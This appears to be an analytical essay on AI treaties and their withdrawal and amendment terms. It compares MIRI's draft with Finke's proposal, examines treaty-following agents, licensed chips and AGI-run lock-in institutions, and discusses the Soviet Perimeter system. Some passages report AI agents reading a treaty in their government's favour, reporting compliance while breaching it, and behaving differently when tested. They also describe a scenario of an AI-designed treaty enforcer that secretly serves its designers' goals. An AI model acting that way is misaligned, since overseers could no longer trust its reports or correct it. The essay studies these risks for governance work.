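In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. MIRI considers superintelligence built with present methods a threat to human survival. The draft bans training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI methods.

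Finke's paper focuses on how such an agreement should end. It assumes a similar limit on training, with NATO and China as members and no technical way for them to shut down one another's chips. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Who can relax the limits | The United States and China together | All members together, or a chosen group of them |
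| If they cannot agree | The limits stay | The agreement ends |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | Four months |
| Duties on leaving | Hand over or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None |
| Position afterwards | Still barred from building dangerous AI | Free to build it |

### Who can revise the limits

In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its initial members are the United States and China, and both must consent to any amendment. Other parties can only recommend changes. Review conferences meet every three years but cannot amend the agreement.

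Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the limits. They also note that states rarely amend arms treaties formally. The NPT and the Outer Space Treaty have never been amended, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have relied on non-binding measures agreed at conferences.

AI changes too fast to rely on formal amendments alone, so the draft agreement gives a technical body some power to adjust the details. Its director can change the training limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's Council approves it. Under snapback, by contrast, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

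The draft's limit on computing would loosen without any amendment as algorithms improved, and either superpower could veto a reduction to correct for this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as much computing today. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent such gains, but inspectors would find them the hardest part to verify.

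An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads the power more widely. A council of 15 states can alter technical limits by majority vote, but every party must accept changes to the main text. If each of 190 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting, all of them would accept only about 15 per cent of the time. The draft makes this easier by letting an amendment that the council recommends pass unless a state rejects it within 90 days, so an undecided government counts as consenting.

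Finke would have the members set up a new organization during the first five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would have to approve them. Finke's model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding limits to a protocol two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke puts the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later.

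If the members cannot agree on conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke does not specify what happens if they cannot agree on that either, but the agreement is to end after five years, so expiry seems to be the default. A state that wanted to race would then only have to withhold consent and wait. In the MIRI draft, the same refusal would leave the limits in place. Both proposals rely on joint revision, and the difference between them comes largely from what happens when members cannot agree.

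### What a state can do after leaving

The MIRI draft allows a state to leave the treaty, but a state that gives notice must spend the next 12 months helping the other parties certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

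The ban still applies to a state after it leaves the treaty. If there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence, any party may take "protective actions" against it, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The same applies to states that never signed. A state that leaves is therefore freed from its duties as a member but loses the AI hardware that members may keep.

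In the earlier example, an epidemic made restraint worth only 0.5 to A. Under Finke's terms, A could give notice and get 1 from an open race. Under the MIRI terms, leaving would make it worse off, because it would lose its chips and still be unable to train the system it needed. Its remedy would be to ask the technical body for an exemption, which the body can grant for medical technology unless the United States or China vetoes it. If A is a smaller country, its voters cannot change the rule, alone or with others, unless both superpowers agree.

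This avoids the difficulty of setting a penalty for leaving that deters states that want to race but still releases states suffering under bad terms. The draft does not try to distinguish between the two. It removes the gain from racing, but also most of the relief that leaving could bring. The result is more like a permanent law than a treaty that states may quit, at least for everyone outside the Council.

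Under Finke's terms, a state that leaves keeps its data centres and can resume training after four months. The other members would probably give notice too as soon as they learned of it, so one state's departure could end the halt for all.

### Whether a rival should believe the promise

A promise to disarm when leaving depends on enforcement, because a government that wants to leave in order to race has every reason to refuse to hand over its chips. The remaining parties would then have 12 months to impose sanctions, sabotage its facilities or attack them. This threat is credible against a small state. But China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so each would hesitate to bomb the other's data centres. Schelling's problem arises again, because carrying out the threat would hurt the state that made it.

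Even a threat that may not be carried out can deter if the harm would be large enough. If A would gain 2 by racing and lose 20 in an attack, it should stay as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in ten. But being ready to strike on credible evidence also creates a risk of striking when the evidence is wrong. Under the draft, parties would promise not to treat justified protective actions as provocation, but that promise would no longer bind a state that had left.

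Inspection is also weakest between the two main rivals. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs consensus on the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. In the book's version, a simple majority can order one. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each superpower's own intelligence services, with which the technical body would share everything it learned. Those services might detect a large data centre, but a small team working on better algorithms would be much harder to find.

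Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build and cite North Korea as a warning. They mention stronger options, such as kill switches that each superpower could use on the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. They also expect that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to enforce the ban. If both governments believed that winning the race would probably be fatal, neither would have much reason to leave.

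Finke asks a rival to believe much less. B only has to trust that A will not cheat in secret and will give four months' warning before it resumes. The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a facility to house them. The members need time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12, so Finke chose the shorter time to be safe.

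This calculation protects a member that wants to leave against an outsider. It was not meant to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves, and it does so only partly. If A gives notice, B can give notice the next day and be free one day after A, so A cannot take B by surprise. But the notice period does not change any existing gap in capability. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and having to announce its withdrawal would not deter a leader that expected to win an open race. If the limit applies only to training, a state could also use the four months to finish a data centre while still technically complying.

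The figure depends on conditions that could change. Finke warns that construction may become faster, and that good monitoring of outsiders would weaken the case for so short a period. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty is doubtful support for this, because several parties had broken it, in spirit or outright, before Japan gave notice, despite the long lock-in.

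The fixed term also brings back the last-period problem, and Finke warns that companies might lobby over its renewal. In Gan's model, a pause becomes too expensive to monitor after about 19 months, well short of five years. B can therefore believe A's signature but should not rely on it for long.

The Iranian case suggests a design that neither proposal contains. The members could raise the limit on training by unanimous agreement for a year at a time, and it would return to the old level unless all of them renewed the increase. Any member could then restore the old limit by refusing to renew, without having to prove a breach. However, a state that was falling behind could use its vote to hold back a rival that had done nothing wrong. The automatic return to the old limit would also restrain only the members that obeyed it.

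### Promises made in 2026

The commitments that companies and governments made in 2026 are far easier to revise than either proposal. In February the AI company Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). Because Anthropic had made the pledge alone, it could change it without anyone's agreement, and the new condition makes the pledge weakest when competitors are close. In September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The same month the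 United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). These arrangements provide for talks and oversight, but they set no limit on AI development from which a government would have to withdraw.

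## Proposals to put enforcement into AI systems and chips

The draft treaties and the promises of 2026 all rely on people to carry out their terms. Researchers have suggested moving that work into the AI agents a state uses, the chips those agents run on, or a lasting institution run by AI, but these designs are all still proposals.

### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, begins by considering states that delegate work to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A human official ordered to breach a treaty may refuse, leak the order or worry about prosecution. An agent built only for loyalty would do none of these things. It might breach the treaty without an order to help its government. A government that meant to comply would struggle to prove that it would.

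A treaty-following agent would refuse to take part in a breach. The article outlines five steps such an agent could use to decide whether to obey. The agent would face this decision if a treaty banned training any system with more than 10²⁴ operations, as the MIRI draft does, and a ministry told it to train three models with 4 × 10²³ operations each and merge them.

1. The agent looks for anything in the goal or the plan that might breach the treaty. The three runs add up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so it flags the merger.
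2. It finds the relevant clause and considers the plausible readings. The limit might apply to each run or to the merged system.
3. If the text does not settle the question, the agent consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates the chance that the plan is a breach, say 40 per cent, and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty accepts, say 10 per cent.
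5. It refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative. At a risk below 10 per cent, it would have gone ahead.

The agent would also consider the sanctions its government might face, but it would refuse to breach the treaty even without them. If sanctions were its only reason to comply, it would breach the treaty whenever its government stood to gain more from the breach than it would lose from the sanctions.

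### Whether the commitment could be irrevocable

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that such agents could make some commitments "nearly irrevocable", such as a leading state's promise to share the future benefits of AI. A lagging state has little reason to believe this promise, since the leader could break it once it was too far ahead for retaliation to work. The promise would be more credible if the leader's own agents managed the transfer of benefits and refused orders to stop it.

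But the article leaves open when and how a treaty should allow withdrawal, derogation (suspending some duties, usually in an emergency) or reservations (opting out of particular clauses). It argues that reservations need not confuse the agents, as long as each agent knows which version of the treaty applies to its state.

If the treaty allowed a state to leave on 12 months' notice, its agents would presumably treat the notice as lawful, help prepare the exit, and drop the constraint when the 12 months ended. The commitment would then be only as hard to revoke as the treaty's text made it. The agents would still refuse to help with a secret breach. That refusal may be most of what a rival needs, because an announced exit gives the rival time to respond.

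If the treaty had no exit clause, the agents would have to decide whether their own government had left it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, they might judge the withdrawal invalid, as many governments judged North Korea's, and keep refusing orders. A government elected on a promise to leave would then depend on agents that would not help it leave.

However, that government could retrain the agents or replace them with agents that ignored the treaty, and nothing in the agents' design prevents this. The article suggests that states could publish their agents' instructions, but it acknowledges that the parties would still have to verify that the agents in use had those instructions and kept them. Programs that read each other have the same weakness, because a state can secretly substitute another program.

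A state could also give the forbidden task to a department whose agents the treaty does not cover. Other states would soon notice if promised benefits stopped arriving, but according to the article, they would take much longer to notice a breach inside a government's own networks, such as the use of agents to automate AI research. Unless someone outside the state can check or block its choice of agents, the state can still revise the agreement unilaterally, whatever the treaty provides.

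### Agents that favour their own side

A state may not need to retrain its agents if they already read the treaty in its favour. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach the models to tell users what they want to hear. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that an agent might therefore offer strained interpretations, or assume unlikely facts that would make its government's plan lawful. In the example, an agent that estimated the risk of a breach at 8 per cent instead of 40 would approve the merger. If both states' agents did this, each state could exceed the limit while its agents reported full compliance.

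An AI agent might also reason that the treaty does not apply to it, because the treaty binds states and the agent is neither a state nor an official. The article's simplest remedy is a clause that expressly covers AI agents.

To address biased readings, the article suggests that the parties could test the agents together until they agree on the results. This may work even though a model's legal explanation may not match how it reached its conclusion, because the parties would judge the agents by their decisions. But the article cites evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. It would leave the final interpretation to independent human experts, who would need to keep up with agents that might argue better than they do.

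In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that developers could probably get the AI systems of the time to refuse to violate international agreements after a few years of substantial work. They warned that this might be extremely difficult for future systems.

Treaties written for agents could also be harder for people to revise. According to the article, agents can process very long texts, so negotiators could write rules for individual military bases or data centres, and conditional rules for technologies that do not exist yet. Such rules might make some amendments unnecessary. But if legislators could understand the treaty only by asking an AI system, their right to revise it would be weaker in practice than the text provides.

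### Licences for chips

A state would find it harder to replace its agents if its chips blocked the new ones from running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could report what the chip has done or block forbidden work. For example, it could allow only approved models to run, or shut the chip down unless it regularly received a new operating licence.

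A licence is a message that its issuer signs with a secret cryptographic key. The chip can check the signature but cannot forge it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed putting thousands of independent security blocks in each chip. Each block would check the licence, so an attacker could not unlock the chip by disabling just one. Each would also generate random numbers to stop the owner from reusing an old licence.

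A chip that needs a licence stops by default, so a rival only has to withhold the next signature to shut it down. This works even if the owner disconnects the chip from the network, which would block a shutdown command.

The effect depends on how many signatures the chip needs. A chip that needs signatures from k of n states stops when n − k + 1 of them refuse. The table below shows this for three states. The last column assumes that each state independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing to sign for a bad reason, such as a technical fault or a political quarrel.

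| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chip | Can its owner keep it running? | Chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | One | Only if both others agree | 14% |
| Two of three | Two | With one ally | 0.7% |
| One of three | Three | Yes, alone | 0.01% |

To preserve a balance of power, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could be able to disable much of the others' AI computing. They do not expect blocs to use this power regularly, but it would let a lagging state press the leader to slow down or share its technology. To prevent abuse, they suggest instead that a licence from any one major state could be enough to keep chips running, so that disabling anyone's chips would take a consensus among those states.

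### A right to halt and a right to resume

These arrangements give states different rights. A right to halt lets B stop A's chips without A's consent, while a right to resume lets A restart them without B's. The two rights cannot both be effective over the same chips, because A could immediately restart whatever B stopped.

A right to halt makes B's threat more credible, especially if B is behind. In the earlier example of a lagging state, B could punish A only by racing, and did better by forgiving it. If B can stop A's chips, A has to hold back, and B gets a payoff of 3 without racing. If the stoppage does not hurt B's own trade, B has no reason of its own to relent, although A might still pay B to do so.

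If A also has a right to halt, it can respond by stopping B's chips. B will then carry out its threat only if it would rather have both countries' chips shut down than let A race. A state that relied less on AI could make this threat more easily.

But the same right makes B's assurance less credible. As Schelling argued, a threat deters only if its target believes it will be safe when it complies. A could keep every term of the treaty and still lose its computing because B wanted a concession or wanted to race while A was unable to. If B wrongly accused A of a breach, A would need B's signature to start computing again.

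The expiry dates of licences also matter, because a party whose licence expires later could gain an advantage by refusing to renew the other's. Suppose licences last three months, with B's beginning on 1 January and A's due for renewal on 1 February. If B refuses to sign on 1 February, A's chips stop at once, but B's keep running until 1 April, so B has two months in which only its chips work. The parties could avoid this by having all licences expire on the same day. Shorter licences would stop a cheater sooner, but would give the parties more occasions to refuse to sign.

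A right to resume has the opposite effects. A no longer has to fear losing its chips while it complies, and its voters can take back control of their own computing. But B can no longer rely on the chips to restrain A. The agreement then resembles an ordinary treaty that A may leave, and its credibility depends on how soon B would notice and respond.

The parties could compromise by setting a time limit. B could stop A's chips for 30 days without anyone else's approval, after which the chips would restart unless a third state agreed that A had broken the rules. This would interrupt a secret training run without leaving A permanently dependent on B. The treaty would also have to prevent B from repeating the halt every month.

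### When only one side breaks the lock

A state may also need a right to resume restricted activity if another state breaches the agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that enforce a common set of rules, which change only when every approving state signs the new version. Suppose state A secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign any change. State B's chips still enforce the rules, so A can race ahead while B remains restricted.

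Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when a state would cheat. The agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let W be the value of winning, p the chance of catastrophe in a race, and q the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Compliance is the better choice when

W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

They take 1.5 as a reasonable upper value for W and 10 per cent as a reasonable lower value for p. A then gains by cheating only if q is above 0.74. If B can respond quickly and keep A's chance of winning to 60 per cent, cheating is worth 0.81, so A complies. If B's chips are still locked and A's chance rises to 90 per cent, cheating is worth about 1.22. The risk of catastrophe would then have to be above 26 per cent to deter A.

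For this reason, Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement in which chips only report what they do would probably be more stable than one in which they enforce the rules, if reporting is enough to control the risks. Each state could abandon its limits as soon as it saw another cheat. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but doubt that this is plausible at present. They also warn that a reporting agreement could collapse into a very fast race, because every state would still have plenty of unrestricted chips.

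The model probably makes agreements look too stable, because it values defeat by people and destruction by AI equally, at 0. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat, and including that preference could make cheating more attractive. The result also depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If W is 2, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe deters a state from cheating only if its chance of winning is below 56 per cent.

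### Changing the rules and leaving

Rules built into chips need revision for technical as well as political reasons, since engineers will find faults in them. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, and the chips shut down if no valid version replaces it. All the approving states must sign a new version, but a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the old one. A single state therefore cannot shut down everyone's chips by refusing to agree to new rules.

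The extension creates another opportunity to cheat. Suppose all the states sign stricter rules after learning of a new danger, and a few of them secretly extend the old version for some of their own data centres. Requiring more signatures would make this harder but also make it easier for a group to coerce the others by blocking an extension. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a secure device that would not sign two conflicting versions.

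Aarne and Petrie also describe a set of minimum rules that chips could fall back on when the current version expires. Small groups of chips could still run any program, and larger groups could run models already known to be safe. Hospitals and companies could then keep working during a political deadlock, which would make the right to halt less useful for extortion. But Aarne and Petrie expect these rules to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

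A state that announced its withdrawal would still own chips that enforced the old rules or required foreign signatures. To escape these controls, it would have to disable them or replace the chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state able to make its own chips could leave gradually, which would give the others a chance to react. When they wrote, no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. The effective notice period would then be the time needed to build a new stock, regardless of the period set in the treaty, but it would be shorter if the state had hidden enough older, unrestricted chips.

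All of this requires rivals to trust the same hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each chip could contain two security processors, one made by each bloc, and lock itself if the two disagreed. This would guard against backdoors, but a faulty processor could also stop the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of these mechanisms in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They thought most methods of verifying AI agreements needed years of research.

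### An institution that outlasts its founders

Under the proposals for agents and chips, governments still control the wider system. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) consider an institution run entirely by artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that such an institution could pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the power to defend itself. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. A ban on racing to build AI could work in much the same way.

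Their argument starts with how to preserve the founders' intentions. Later readers of a written treaty have to guess what its founders would have wanted in a new situation. With AGI, the founders could instead store an artificial mind that understood their goals and could judge new cases. Error correction would keep its data accurate, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

The institution would also have to keep carrying out those intentions. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI systems the intended goals. They expect developers could solve this with enough time and effort, because developers can test AI systems in many simulated situations and may learn to read their thoughts. If a system's goals might drift as it learned, the institution could restart a clean copy for each important decision, or have many copies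 vote. It could also keep its systems away from ideas that tended to change their goals, if necessary by halting progress in philosophy.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent outsiders from disrupting it. Finnveden and colleagues assume it already has military and economic dominance, which would let it monitor everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. A state would be unable to withdraw from an AI agreement, since the institution would treat a serious attempt to regain military independence as a threat.

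### Permanent mistakes

Having copies of the AI vote protects the institution much better against random errors than against shared ones. If nine copies each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. But if all nine have learned the same mistaken definition of dangerous AI, they will all give the same wrong answer. Better testing would not help if the founders had chosen a bad goal, because the institution would carry it out faithfully.

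Finnveden and colleagues recognise this danger, warning that stable institutions could threaten humanity's whole future if their values were poorly chosen and too inflexible. But they think some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values or liberal democracy to survive in the long run. They argue mainly that such institutions are feasible, and accept that perhaps almost nobody would want to create one whose goals its founders could not later change.

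Their definition of stability allows revision. An institution could resist every source of change except the decisions of certain people, and one of their examples of a lasting goal is that future decisions be democratic. The founders could also give the institution an end date. A treaty might therefore fix the procedure for changing its limits while leaving the limits themselves open to change.

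The founders would still have to define who could vote, what majority was needed, and how to tell a free decision from one obtained by threats or manipulation. If those definitions were permanent, a mistake in them could take away the right to revise everything else.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor to enforce a peace treaty between the two countries, which then install chips that can run only that system. Both governments trust the successor, but it serves the goals of the AI systems that designed it. Inspectors could have confirmed that every chip was running the agreed program without discovering what the program would do.

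## The Soviet Perimeter system and automated retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to help carry out its threat of nuclear retaliation even if the leaders who had made the threat were dead. The system would have relayed an order for a counterattack if an American strike had wiped out the leadership in Moscow. Former Soviet officials disagree about how much of it would have worked without people.

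### The doomsday machine and the threat left to chance

The American strategist Herman Kahn described the extreme case in 1960. His doomsday machine was a computer connected to sensors across the United States and to a buried device that could destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device without human approval. Kahn did not recommend building it, but used it to show that a deterrent can be frightening and certain and still be unacceptable because it may fail. In Schelling's model of threats, the machine makes punishment certain but also maximizes the threatener's own loss from it.

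Schelling suggested another way to make such threats believable, "the threat that leaves something to chance." A government cannot easily convince a nuclear-armed rival that it would start a nuclear war on purpose, because it would be destroying itself. But it can put its forces on alert or move troops into a disputed city, which raises the chance that a war starts against its wishes. Suppose the rival would lose 5 units by giving way and 100 in a war. It should give way once holding out carries a risk of war above 5 per cent. If the crisis adds a 2 per cent risk each day, the total risk passes 5 per cent on the third day and reaches about 18 per cent after ten. But the government that made the threat runs the same risk and may be the one that gives way.

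Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that the usual ways of raising the risk, such as authorizing junior officers to launch, still depend on a person to fire. They argue that an automated launch system makes a nuclear threat more credible because it needs no such person, but they consider these systems extremely dangerous and advise against building them.

### How Perimeter worked

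In the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, Soviet leaders began to fear that a sudden strike would kill them before they could respond. David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the Dead Hand, described this fear in an interview with Daily Kos (2009).

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explained the resulting system, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials who confirmed key details. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, recorded what several senior Soviet officials said about it. Another part of the sequence comes from a Wired article quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Together, these accounts give the following steps.

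1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, switches the system on. It does this by sending a special radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation, tremors and a jump in air pressure.
3. If the sensors find them, the system checks its link to the General Staff. If the link works and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down.
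4. If the link is dead, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. When the order goes out, command rockets take off from silos or mobile launchers. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmit the order to fire.
6. The nuclear missiles receive the order and launch without any action by their crews.

The Soviet military rehearsed the last steps on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to it, and the missile launched towards a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence saw two missiles fired 40 minutes apart and at first took it for an ordinary test. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery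 Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system.

Perimeter changed whose refusal could stop a launch. Normally, a missile crew that doubted its orders might not carry them out. Perimeter bypassed the crews, so only the General Staff, by leaving the system off, or the people in the bunker could prevent a counterattack.

### Who would have given the order

The witnesses disagree most about the bunker.

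| Witness | Role | What would have launched the command rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | Sensors, without anyone pressing a button |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff officer | Not a fully automatic system, because the idea was too dangerous |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Sensors in his own design, which the military never adopted |
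| Blair's sources, 1993 | Designers and operators | Sensors, with a small team for certain mechanical steps |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Perimeter specialist | An officer in the bunker |

Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, and that the director of his institute and the Communist Party official in charge of military industry had approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then turned it down. Surikov said Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines months earlier that the automatic system existed.

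Danilevich, who had worked for Akhromeev, also said that the idea went no further. He told Hines and colleagues that the reason was that "automation is automation", and such a system could start a nuclear war by accident. His evidence has some extra weight because the record of his interview comes from a tape, while those of the other two come from notes. But it is not fully consistent either, because earlier in the same interview he described a command missile that would signal the remaining weapons to fire once tremors showed that a massive strike had landed.

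The command rockets are the most certain part of the system, since several witnesses described them and the Soviet military tested one. The evidence also suggests that a launch required a human decision in the bunker, because two officials close to the matter said the military had rejected a fully automatic trigger. It is less clear how much discretion the bunker team had, since people who carry out mechanical steps from a checklist may have no more than a sensor does. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts also differ on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

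The system's present state is even harder to establish. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it. The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) reported in Wired that Yarynich said upgrades were continuing and that he was no longer sure whether the officer would press a button or turn a key. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the system may still be active in some form.

### A deterrent kept secret

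The Soviet government did not tell the United States about Perimeter. This makes little sense on Schelling's account of commitment, because a threat cannot influence a side that does not know about it. Thompson gave three explanations, which The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) reproduces. The Soviets were secretive by habit, they worried that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it to deter themselves.

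The last explanation comes from Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads", according to a passage from Thompson's article in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Leaders might have needed cooling down because they had so little time to decide. According to Korobushin, satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar could confirm it about 14 minutes before. A leader who expected to lose the power to retaliate when the missiles landed had to decide within those 14 minutes, perhaps in response to a false alarm. If retaliation would follow even after the leader's death, the leader had much less to lose by waiting.

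This is a plausible account of what the system could do, but weaker evidence of why the Soviet Union built it. Perimeter removed only one reason to launch early, and a leader who panicked could still give the order. Korobushin said that his forces had prepared to launch before American missiles landed and had spent billions of rubles on fast communications for that purpose. Surikov went further and told Hines that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their systems could survive an attack and respond. Neither description fits a leadership that trusted Perimeter enough to wait. Blair gives a simpler purpose, to stop a surprise attack from paralysing the arsenal. Restraint may have been a welcome side effect.

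Danilevich also said that Soviet officials at every level publicly threatened a full response to a single American nuclear weapon. He called these statements propaganda and said that the leaders would actually have met to discuss what to do. They wanted the credibility of an automatic response while keeping their freedom to decide. A rival that suspected this would have discounted the threat. A visible machine that retaliated automatically could have removed the doubt, but only by taking away the leaders' chance to decide.

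### What one officer's judgment was worth

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered a false alarm in the system's satellites. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, described Petrov's reasoning in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). Petrov expected a real surprise attack to involve an overwhelming number of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that new technology often breaks. An automatic system would have accounted for neither point unless its designers had thought to include it.

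Passing on Petrov's warning would probably have been less dangerous than Schwartz and Horowitz suggest when they write that Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation immediately. By Korobushin's account, commanders did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, and on that day there were none to track. Perimeter would not have responded to the false alarm either, because no bombs had exploded and Moscow was still in contact.

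Petrov's judgment was valuable because he had information that the warning system did not use. The officer in Perimeter's bunker would have had little such information. His sensors would report explosions, his line to Moscow would be dead, and he would have a checklist he had been trained to follow. Thompson suspected that any officer in that position would launch. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

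That uncertainty would have done little harm to deterrence. By Schelling's formula, a chance of retaliation above 1 per cent would deter an attacker that stood to lose 99 times its possible gain. The Soviet Union could therefore leave the decision to an officer who might well refuse. An agreement that relies on fines or lost chips needs a much higher chance of punishment, more than one in five in the earlier example, so each person who is free to refuse weakens the threat more.

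### Why a threat differs from an agreement

The United States never consented to Perimeter. It had no right to inspect the system, object to its design or ask for a fault to be fixed, even though Americans would have died if it had failed. The Soviet government could redesign it, leave it off or scrap it without asking anyone, but would have lost this right of unilateral revision once an attack killed its leaders. Under an agreement with joint revision, by contrast, every party that a mistake could harm has some part in correcting it.

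Mistakes also differ in whether anyone can repair them. If a licensing system wrongly stops a data centre, its owner can restart the chips and claim compensation. This is why, in the earlier example of machine-imposed fines, an agreement could survive one error in ten rounds. A retaliation system has to be far more reliable because an accidental war can't be undone. Suppose the system halves the yearly risk of an attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and that an accidental war would be as bad as an attack. The system is worth having only if it causes such a war less than once in 2,000 years on average. To be 95 per cent confident of this from experience alone, its operators would need about 6,000 years without an accident. Four decades without one show little about Perimeter's safety, especially since Korobushin said the system was normally off.

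The contrast does not hold for every AI agreement. MIRI's draft treaty would allow military strikes on data centres, and in some models of an AI race, responding to a breach could end in catastrophe for everyone. Such punishments would be as permanent as a nuclear launch, and the Soviet reasons for keeping people in the chain would apply to them too. Those reasons are much weaker for a penalty that the parties can refund.

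### A proposal for an American dead hand

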